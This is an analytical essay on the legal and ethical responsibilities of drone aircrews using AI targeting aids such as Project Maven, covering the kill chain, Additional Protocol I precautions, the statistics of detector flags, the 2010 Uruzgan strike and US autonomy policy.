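# Ethical and legal responsibilities of aircrews operating AI-enabled remotely piloted aircraft

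## How the crews work and where AI enters

A remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) is flown by a crew on the ground, often from thousands of kilometres away. Armed RPAs entered combat on 7 October 2001, when an American MQ-1 Predator fired a Hellfire missile at the start of the war in Afghanistan. The number of round-the-clock US RPA patrols rose from four in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Duray, 2019). The US Air Force's most common RPA is now the MQ-9 Reaper, which carries cameras, Hellfire missiles and 500-pound laser-guided bombs.

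Since 2017 the United States has added artificial intelligence to this work, mostly as AI decision support, meaning software that detects, labels, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. The aircrew still watch the target and release the weapon. They answer to the law of armed conflict (the international rules on how war may be fought), to their force's orders and to their consciences. How much anyone can fairly ask of them depends on what they can see, what they decide and what others have already decided. These can be hard to separate, because a Reaper strike involves far more people than the two in the ground station.

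### Who takes part

According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator, who operates the sensors and guides the weapons. The sensor operator usually guides a missile by holding a laser on the aim point. A mission coordinator joins them "when required", according to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. Royal Air Force crews routinely include a third person. *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025) describes RAF Reaper crews of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence analyst, who work from RAF Waddington in England or from Creech in Nevada and operate an aircraft that can stay up for 20 hours. American crews more often get their analysis from intelligence units elsewhere, by text chat and voice.

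*Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023) sets out the U.S. Air Force's rules for who must be in which seat. During quiet periods above 2,000 feet, one qualified pilot can operate the aircraft alone, with the sensor operator's seat empty. When live weapons or the laser are in use, a sensor operator who is qualified or training to qualify must operate the laser. The pilot in command announces every change to the master arm switch, which arms the weapons. Crews also change over mid-mission, one seat at a time, so the pilot who fires may not be the one who watched the target earlier. The incoming crew member must make sure they get a proper briefing.

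During a firefight, the person outside the ground station whom a crew hears from most is the joint terminal attack controller, a service member trained to direct air attacks near friendly troops. The controller speaks for a ground commander and passes the crew a "nine-line", a standard nine-item request that includes the target's position and description and the location of friendly forces. *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives an example of how fast this can happen. An officer in charge of RPA training told the magazine that a new pilot, aged 23, received a nine-line on sitting down at the controls and fired a first shot less than ten minutes later.

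The air operations centre, further back, is the headquarters that runs the day's flying. Its staff match aircraft to targets, and a military lawyer (a judge advocate in American usage) advises them. Video analysts, sometimes on another continent, watch the same pictures as the crew. Someone also holds engagement authority, the power to approve the attack. "Strike commander" is a convenient name for that person, but it is a role rather than a rank, and different people can hold it.

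### One strike, step by step

In deliberate targeting, staffs choose targets and schedule aircraft against them in advance, with detailed planning generally starting 72 hours before the mission day. Dynamic targeting covers targets outside that plan, such as a possible target that a Reaper crew comes across unexpectedly, and sometimes has to be finished within minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides a dynamic strike into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

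Commanders decide what matters and where to look before the *find* step begins. Within those limits, the sensor operator or an analyst watching the same feed notices something that is only a candidate at this stage, such as a vehicle where vehicles do not usually stop.

To *fix* a possible target, the crew and analysts work out what it is and exactly where it is. The sensor operator zooms in or switches between daylight and infrared cameras, and the analysts compare the picture with other intelligence. Operations centre staff can often divert another aircraft's camera to help on their own authority, though the air commander decides some diversions. This step produces a positive identification, a decision the Air Force treats as crucial to having a valid target.

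*Track* consists mostly of the sensor operator keeping the camera continuously on the target. If the vehicle disappears under trees and a similar one comes out the other side, the crew may have to fix or even find the target again.

The step that airmen call *target* involves the most paperwork and can be the longest of the six. Staff in the operations centre check the proposed target against the rules of engagement (the orders governing when and how the force may use its weapons), the law of war and the list of places nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, pick a weapon and an aircraft, and get approval from whoever holds engagement authority. The lawyer's advice matters most at this step.

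In the *engage* step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The pilot arms and releases the weapon. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the aim point until impact. A laser-guided missile steers toward the laser spot, so moving the spot in time can divert the missile to empty ground. In the *assess* step, the crew or another aircraft's crew checks what the weapon did, and the strike commander decides whether to attack again.

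An armed RPA blurs this order. Because one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, the find and fix steps can happen almost together, and the Air Force accepts that the target and engage steps may then proceed without a long approval process. It also concedes that deciding faster adds risk, because there is less time to coordinate.

Who holds engagement authority also varies. For targets in the day's plan, it is normally the weapon's operator, which here means the crew. For unplanned targets, the Air Force wants the authority to sit with the command post that has the best information, and the crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. Commanders can also delegate the authority to the crew, along with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. The pilot therefore acts on someone else's approval in some strikes and gives the approval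 in others. In either case, the Air Force explicitly includes aircrews among those responsible for complying with the rules of engagement.

Duray, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, recounts a strike that shows how many people can share in a single attack. Four Reapers attacked a training camp of nearly a hundred men in a canyon with a floor 15 feet wide. An outside authority gave final clearance just before release, and the crews worked out the timing among themselves, so that bombs and missiles hit two groups, two to three miles apart, within a second of each other. Later, with clearance from outside both crews, one crew fired a Hellfire at men it had never seen, and a second crew that had been tracking them guided the missile in. Duray advocates leaving crews alone to run strikes like this, and he withholds the place and date, so outsiders cannot check his report that every fighter was killed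 or wounded.

### Four jobs for AI

Writers on military AI classify systems by the human's role. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed without that person's action, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless the person intervenes. A single strike can involve both arrangements, which is one reason to consider each use of AI separately.

**Detecting and labelling objects in video.** Before software did any of this, analysts stared at screens for six to eleven hours at a time, according to Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then the Pentagon's director of defense intelligence for warfighter support (AIwire, 2017). The Pentagon responded with Project Maven, which Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, started on 26 April 2017 by signing the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work gave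 the team the narrow first task of supplying software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State.

The method is ordinary computer vision. Human labelers mark trucks, buildings and people in a large stock of footage, and training adjusts a neural network until its marks match theirs. On new video, the network draws a box around each object it detects, labels it and gives a score between 0 and 1. Colonel Drew Cukor, one of the project's leaders, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to Military Embedded Systems. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first product reached the Middle East that December and picked out features in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone.

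Software of this kind remains in use in 2026. It changes the watcher's job from searching the whole picture to checking what the software has marked and looking for what it has missed. Maven was first used in analysts' work rather than in the cockpit, so a crew can receive the software's label as a chat message from an analyst, without the bounding box or confidence score.

A case from Syria shows how the label can affect a real decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars mainly about civilian harm after Maven's introduction, draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which helicopters carried out. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told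 the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. People made every formal decision that night, but they might not have considered attacking the vehicle if the software had not detected it.

**Combining feeds and proposing targets.** Intelligence staff used to carry information between separate systems by hand, comparing a radar track in one with a drone picture in another. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the feeds on one display and helps staff move from a detection to a target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

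Maven has spread further than any other AI function described here. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, mainly because of the war against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with a permanent line in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley was promoting the system, and his figure doesn't show how many of the targets were proposed by software or how many were struck by RPA crews.

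AI changes a crew's work mostly through the information that reaches the crew from outside. In the older pattern, a crew might watch a compound for days and help build the case against the people in it. A system that fuses data from several sources can send the ground station a target with that case already made. The crew then looks at the target last and only briefly, although everyone is formally still in the loop.

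**Flying the aircraft.** Reaper pilots near the runway used to take off and land by hand, passing control to a distant crew for the mission. *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022) explains that the U.S. Air Force has been introducing automatic take-off and landing over a satellite link, and that the aircraft can fly itself to a preset area and wait there if communications fail. Much of this is conventional automation and needs no machine learning. The sensor operator's role during an automatic landing is an example of a person on the loop, because the operator monitors the approach and calls for a go-around if the aircraft strays outside its limits.

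Having one crew supervise several armed aircraft would go a step further, but for the Reaper's replacement this is still only a plan. The four Reapers over Duray's canyon needed four crews. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the Iran war and wants a cheaper successor in large numbers, sooner than it had intended. Aviation Week's *MQ-9 Replacement Opens Door To Futuristic Air War Concept* says the concept involves swarming aircraft cheap enough to lose. Keeping two people per aircraft seems hard to sustain in such a swarm. A pilot who now flies one aircraft would assign tasks to a group and look closely only at whichever one seemed to need it.

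On a Reaper, the sensor operator guides the weapon in its last seconds, and the timing can be very tight. In another of Duray's accounts, a crew had to hit a man on a motorcycle after he left the main road and before he entered a courtyard with civilians in it. The pilot had seven seconds from first sight to release. Under the 2023 manual, a human sensor operator still works the laser for every live shot that uses one.

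Small attack drones automate more of the attack. In Ukraine both sides have used models on which the operator picks a target on the screen and software then tracks it and steers the drone, even after jamming has cut the video link. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can divert the drone to empty ground. Governments aim much of their policy on autonomous weapons at systems near this end of the range of autonomy.

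### The pickup by the road

In an invented case, a Reaper crew of two watches a pickup stop near a road at night. Three people get out. They appear as pale shapes on the infrared picture, and each seems to hold something long. Detection software draws a box round each of them and labels all three "armed", with a score of 0.87. A ground commander with troops in the area holds engagement authority and wants a strike within ninety seconds, before the truck moves off. The controller is already reading out the nine-line.

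The score measures how strongly the picture matches what the network was trained to label "armed". It amounts to an 87 per cent chance only if someone has tested the software on similar footage, at night and from that height, and found it right about 87 times in 100. Even then, if the three labels were independent of one another, the chance that all of them were correct would be 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.66. They are probably not independent, since whatever makes the software mislabel one blurred shape may make it mislabel the next. The label "armed" also describes only an object in someone's hands, and the network has no labels to distinguish insurgents from police or herders with rifles.

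Of the six steps, the software has done the find step and appears to have done much of the fix step. The sensor operator is now doing the track step. The crew has ninety seconds to look at the picture themselves and complete the whole target step, including checking the no-strike list and estimating who else is nearby. If the sensor operator thinks one of the long shapes is a shovel, the time to say so is before the pilot releases the missile. After that, the only remedy is to steer the missile away with the laser while it is still in the air.

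## What the law of armed conflict requires before and during an attack

The written rules for a strike like the one on the pickup come mainly from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49 applies its protections for civilians to air attacks on targets on land. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India and Turkey are not parties either. An RAF crew at Creech must therefore follow the treaty, while an American crew at the same base must follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

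In practice the two crews have nearly the same duties. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the targeting rules as existing in both the protocol and customary law. The customary rules also cover wars between a state and an armed group, the kind in which armed RPAs first became common. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), written by experts working with a Harvard research programme, restates the rules for air forces. The manual is not binding, but lawyers use it as a guide. Under its Rule 39, the duty to take precautions applies equally to unmanned aircraft.

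### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

**Distinction** is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Article 48 states the rule, and the next few articles define its terms. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An object such as a truck may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether the three people beside the pickup may lawfully be attacked depends on who they are and what they are doing, and what they are holding is only evidence of that.

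**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a strike may have been unlawful to launch even if it kills no civilians. Harm to a passer-by whom nobody could have foreseen does not make a strike disproportionate. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

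Article 57 sets out **precautions in attack**, the most practical of the three. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit, but a warning is rarely possible when the target is a moving vehicle. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, forces must choose the one that is less dangerous to civilians.

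Choosing a method of attack includes choosing its timing and direction. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives the example of pilots in the 1991 Gulf War who were instructed to attack urban bridges lengthwise so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river. Duray's crew were taking the same kind of precaution when they had seven seconds to hit a motorcyclist before he reached a courtyard where there were civilians.

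These duties come before the proportionality judgment and continue during it, as Dorsey (2025) emphasises in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an analysis of AI-enabled targeting. If software estimates that a strike will kill two civilians, the staff must first ask whether waiting ten minutes or using a smaller weapon would reduce that number to zero, and only then whether two is too many.

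### Whether a crew "plans or decides"

The duties to verify the target and choose the method of attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Whether that includes the crew depends on who holds engagement authority. A pilot with delegated authority decides, and so has these duties directly, while one who releases a weapon on a ground commander's approval is carrying out someone else's decision. The sensor operator seldom decides in either case.

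Some states have tried to limit the duty to take certain precautions to commanders above a given level. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) rejected this limit because nothing in the treaty text supports it, and argued that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution. That test suits RPA crews better than one based on rank, since a junior pilot may be the only person with both a clear view and control of the weapon.

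The duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends further down the chain of command. Article 57 requires this once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must act. Quéguiner, a lawyer at the ICRC, reads this as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. In his example, an aircrew has orders to destroy a command centre and then sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation, and they may not attack without it.

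Other lawyers have objected that a pilot in a large operation cannot judge proportionality. If the plan is to destroy every bridge on a river, the military advantage comes from destroying the whole set, and a pilot looking at one bridge will underestimate it. Quéguiner accepts that planners may know more about a target's value, but he gives the example of a tank driver who is about to fire on a bridge when he sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The planners could not have counted those people, so the driver must at least pause and ask. On this view, crews can usually rely on the staff's judgment of a target's value, but they must themselves take account of anything only they can see.

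The duty to suspend an attack is harder to apply when the sensor operator only suspects that one of the long shapes is a shovel rather than a rifle. It has not yet "become apparent" that anyone is a civilian, so a strict reader could argue that the duty has not begun. The U.S. Air Force manual for the MQ-9 addresses most of this problem by requiring the aircrew to positively identify the target before releasing a weapon. An operator who cannot tell a rifle from a shovel therefore has a reason to speak up, whoever gave the clearance.

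Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law prohibits, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) pointed out in response to Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. The crew must therefore still suspend an attack when the law requires it, even if the attack was cleared under permissive rules of engagement.

Duray describes an attack in which one crew fired a missile at men it had never seen while another crew guided it. The firing crew had to trust the other crew's identification of the targets. After launch, only the guiding crew could see whether a child had walked into view, and only that crew could move the laser. The duty to suspend an attack can still apply at that point, so a crew's ability to divert the missile matters as much as its authority to do so. Quéguiner recounts that in April 1999 a NATO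 pilot noticed a church near the radar site under attack and steered the weapon into woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

### When in doubt

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt triggers its rule. If any doubt at all ruled out an attack, hardly any air attacks would be lawful.

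According to Quéguiner, the law does not demand absolute certainty, but bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction, and a commander who has doubts must seek more information before attacking. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, quote the ICRC's guidance as requiring the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". Those circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to one's own forces or to civilians. A pickup driving at a pinned-down patrol could therefore call for a different amount of checking than an identical pickup parked by a field.

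The United States long rejected any presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual asserted that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" in customary law, a passage that another Lieber Institute commentary quotes alongside the treaty. The manual also expressed concern that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and commanders and other decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

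The manual's new wording is weaker than the treaty's, under which doubt alone triggers the presumption. The manual's presumption gives way once information "indicates" a military objective, and a person can have such information and still have doubts. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also writing for the Lieber Institute, call the presumption a misnomer and point to a footnote that qualifies it. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described the presumption as a legal duty but added that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments. The same revision introduced a section on feasible steps to verify a target, so a commander cannot lawfully rely on the first indication alone.

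Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objects from the opposite side of the debate. Cox argues in the Lieber Institute series that targeting almost always involves doubt, so an adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status must also be able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption, and the manual gives no figure. Every practitioner Cox had spoken to disliked the change. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found that the revision changed the department's reading of the law but left unclear how to implement it. An earlier proposal, which other Lieber Institute contributors supported, would have protected anyone whom the officer was "not fairly confident" was a lawful target. That standard gives no figure either, but a crew could at least ask themselves whether they were fairly confident.

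### What AI changes in "feasible"

HPCR defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking account of all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The protocol uses a softer phrase, "all reasonable precautions", for operations at sea or in the air. A Reaper crew firing at a truck must still follow the fuller, stricter list of precautions, because Article 49 applies it to attacks on land targets.

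States have not agreed on how these rules apply to AI. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* still proposed precautions in attack as a topic for governments to discuss. Lawyers therefore reason from older tools, such as reconnaissance aircraft and guided bombs.

A label can count as part of verification. Article 57 does not list approved sources, and commanders have always relied on informants, radar and other people's reading of photographs. But a label does not help with every part of verification. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the work into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the pickup case, legal qualification means determining which people the law allows the force to attack, classification means determining whether these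 three are such people, and identification or location means determining whether the shapes on the screen are the people the force has in mind. The label "armed" helps a little with classification but not with legal qualification.

Accurate sensor data can still lead to a wrong conclusion about a target. In Iraq in 2003, American forces intercepted satellite phone signals to locate enemy leaders for strikes. Quéguiner, relying on a Human Rights Watch investigation, points out that finding a phone does not show who is holding it. He considers such strikes hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction when the attackers were not sure who the target was.

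A crew with ninety seconds also cannot audit a neural network. Leins and Durham ask whether commanders can be expected to know how to interrogate their data, and to what degree. The people who test and field the software must do much of this work. HPCR's manual requires verification based on information that is "reasonably available", and a test report showing that the software performs badly at night is available to the force even if nobody has told the crew. Quéguiner holds people responsible along the whole chain, including those who supply unreliable intelligence and those who make negligent decisions with reliable intelligence.

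The law tolerates honest mistakes by people who took all feasible precautions, but a good average does not excuse every error. A committee advising the war crimes prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia observed that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. Quéguiner adds that investigators must still examine the particular incident, and that a force must adjust precautions that have led to civilian losses. If a detector repeatedly mislabels shepherds in one valley, a force cannot excuse those errors by citing the detector's 95 per cent accuracy elsewhere.

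**Must a force use AI that it already has?** The closest precedent is the argument over precision weapons. Some lawyers maintain that no rule requires a force to use the most discriminating weapon, and that such a rule would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. HPCR's manual says there is no general duty to use guided weapons, but that in some situations a force cannot meet its other obligations without them. Quéguiner goes further, arguing that states need not buy the most precise systems but must use those they have whenever practically possible. He makes the same argument about means of reconnaissance.

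Applied to AI, Quéguiner's position would require a crew to switch on a detector that reliably finds children near a target, but not one untested in similar conditions, which may make verification worse. Better tools can also expand what a force is expected to foresee. For example, a commander whose software has predicted that a strike will cut a hospital's water supply can hardly call the loss unexpected. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes decision support as structuring what decision-makers can "foresee, compare and justify", particularly when they attack civilian infrastructure.

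**Does a faster system leave less time for checks?** Sometimes the enemy's actions set the deadline. If a pickup truck will reach friendly troops in ninety seconds, the crew has at most ninety seconds for checks. Quéguiner accepts that targets that appear suddenly call for a faster analysis by set criteria, but insists that it must still leave room for practical precautions. According to the Human Rights Watch investigation he cites, American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 usually worked well for planned targets but much less well for sudden ones.

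Other deadlines come from the attacker's own pace, and it is difficult to see why these should lower the standard. If software spots the pickup five minutes before a person would have, the crew has five more minutes to look. The checking time shrinks only if the force uses those minutes on another target. In *Algorithms of war*, ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023) question the usual assumption that a higher tempo is a benefit. In Israel's case, critics have argued that AI suggests targets too quickly for the attacker to take every feasible precaution. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the Israeli military replies that its procedures require a series of steps to confirm each target and reduce civilian harm.

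The Pentagon's AI chief reported roughly 340 targets a day for the Iran war. Spending an hour checking each one would take 340 team-hours a day, or about fifteen teams working round the clock. A large military could staff that many teams if it chose to, so the number of targets alone does not settle the dispute.

In the United States, by contrast, Hegseth has recently replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the teams that studied the civilian surroundings of targets, according to Human Rights Watch. Senior officers had advised him to keep the wider programme for reducing civilian harm, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). The article also reports that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the Pentagon may partly restore the programme.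 The cuts may not have caused these deaths, since the United States also went to war with Iran in that period, but they do change what a crew can do. A check that was feasible when the crew could reach an analyst by chat may not be feasible when that post is empty, even though the state chose to empty it. The better legal argument against such a choice is the duty of constant care, which covers military operations as a whole and not only the final minutes before an attack.

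### How much a flag is worth

Suppose that software flags 90 per cent of the vehicles that carry fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The chance that a flagged vehicle carries fighters depends on these rates and on how common such vehicles are in the area being searched. The following figures show the results for every 1,000 vehicles.

| Vehicles carrying fighters | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged vehicles carrying fighters |
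|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2 in 100) | 18 | 49 | 18 ÷ 67, about 27% |
| 200 (20 in 100) | 180 | 40 | 180 ÷ 220, about 82% |

If *p* is the proportion of vehicles carrying fighters, the share of flags that are correct is 0.90*p* ÷ (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

On the first road, nearly three in four flags are false because the software has many more ordinary vehicles to misidentify. On the second, about four in five flags are correct. The box on the screen looks the same on both roads, so a crew that has learned to trust the software near a front line may trust it as much on a market road, where that trust is not justified. The software is much better at ruling vehicles out. On the first road, only 2 of the 933 vehicles it does not flag carry fighters.

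The score beside a box measures only how well the picture fits the label. Even if testing has shown that such scores match real frequencies, those frequencies will change when the software is used in a place with fewer armed people. Knowing that an armed man is a fighter also does not settle whether the crew may attack. Article 41 protects a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to defend himself. If a vehicle carries two fighters and four children, the fighters are lawful targets, but attacking the vehicle may still be disproportionate.

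On any reading, the doubt rule prohibits an attack based only on a flag that is wrong three times in four. Lawyers could disagree about the 82 per cent case, where almost one attack in five would hit a vehicle with no fighters in it. The law provides no threshold, but software that ranks targets needs one, and whoever sets it makes part of the legal judgment in advance. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a wider tendency for AI to make deliberately open-ended legal standards more mechanical.

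Checking a weak flag against a second source helps little if that source tends to repeat the software's errors. On the first road, suppose an observer on the ground has the same error rates as the software but makes errors independently of it. If the observer also reports fighters, the probability rises from 27 per cent to about 87. Now suppose the second source is instead an analyst watching the same video. Whatever made the software misclassify a bundle of tools as a rifle may mislead the analyst too. If the analyst agrees with all 18 correct flags and with 44 of the 49 false ones, the probability rises only to 29 per cent, and the crew knows hardly more than before. This is so even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

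Confirming a target requires new information, such as a view from another angle, data from a different kind of sensor, or longer observation of what the people do. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners sought such information only after NATO had bombed a convoy in Yugoslavia several times. They began to doubt that the vehicles were military because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups, so they suspended the attack for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. When its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, the planners cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but notes that the planners may still be held responsible for not having had those doubts before the first bombs fell.

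### Uruzgan, 2010

An American strike in Afghanistan, years before crews had this kind of software, shows how people can fail to meet the same duties. On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were fighting near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, while three vehicles carrying 30 civilians were travelling on a main road in the area. A Predator crew in Nevada watched the vehicles and reported to the troops on the ground. The Americans mistook the convoy for Taliban fighters trying to get round their position, and attack helicopters fired missiles and rockets into it. The strike killed about two dozen civilians, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

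Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army investigated and found that the crew's reporting had been "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that they had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). In the official summary released by DVIDS, the US military's media service, he also faulted command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation or give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were heading.

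The crew neither approved the attack nor fired the weapons. On the narrowest reading of Article 57, they did not "plan or decide upon" it, and the duty to verify belonged to the ground commander. But the commander could verify only through what others told him. According to the summary of McHale's findings in CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, his order rested on the crew's reports and on flawed analysis by the commanders above. HPCR's manual avoids the difficulty by requiring constant care from everyone involved in planning, ordering and executing an attack. The test of practical ability also supports requiring such care from the crew, because they could watch the vehicles and describe them accurately, including details that did not fit the theory.

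Lack of time is a weak excuse here. There was some pressure early on. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction published by Geographical Imaginations, reports that at 5:31 that morning the commander of an AC-130 gunship overhead warned that it had fuel to stay only about five more minutes without a fire mission. Yet McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours, which would have allowed a great deal of verification. Instead, much of the chain worked from the same account of the convoy, so agreement between its members added little, just as a second look at the same video adds little to a flag.

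Better software might have helped if it had marked signs of civilians and nobody had been able to leave them out of a report. But it might also have labeled men "armed" when the crew already believed they were insurgents. Either way, someone would have had to pass on the evidence against an attack as carefully as the evidence for it.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six US officers and ordered a review of counterinsurgency training. The punishments included memoranda of reprimand, which are administrative and involve no trial. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew further, with the aim of changing crew training. In a statement that June, the US Air Force (2010) expressed deep regret and attributed the failings to more units than McHale's harshest phrases had. It described discrepancies in communication, experience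 and decision-making among ground and air units, including the special operations forces, their operations centres and the crew in Nevada.

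## What counts as human judgment over the use of force

In Uruzgan, an officer with the proper authority approved the attack without clearly understanding who was in the vehicles, so his approval shows only that someone gave permission. Formal approval is an act the rules recognise as permission, such as a commander clearing a strike or a pilot pressing a button. Effective control is the ability to change what happens, for instance by holding fire or steering a missile away. Human judgment is a person's own assessment of whether to use force.

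People can have one of these without the others. Duray describes one crew firing a missile that another crew guided. The guiding crew could have diverted the missile, although the clearance came from outside both crews. An analyst watching the same video from another continent may judge the scene better than anyone but have no power to act on that judgment.

AI makes it easy to keep formal approval while the other two shrink. If software finds the pickup, labels the people beside it and proposes a missile, the pilot still presses the button and the log still records a human decision. Whether the pilot exercised any judgment depends on what happened in the ninety seconds before pressing the button.

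### What American and British policy asks

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in November 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed level, and the US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of war and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon has exercised judgment in the Pentagon's sense, so the directive does not require anyone to operate the controls afterwards.

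The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It also calls for training on what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and for displays that trained operators can easily understand. Testers must check that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for further input.

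The Pentagon has also had five principles for AI since 2020. Major James Hurley's *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) lists them as responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability. Traceability and governability matter most in a ground station. Traceability means that operators can understand why a system produced an output. Governability means that the system stays within the authority people gave it and that they can switch it off when it doesn't behave as intended.

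More recent policy emphasizes speed. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI. This does not contradict the directive, but whoever redesigns a workflow also decides how much time a crew gets to look at a target, and the directive's word "appropriate" gives that person little guidance.

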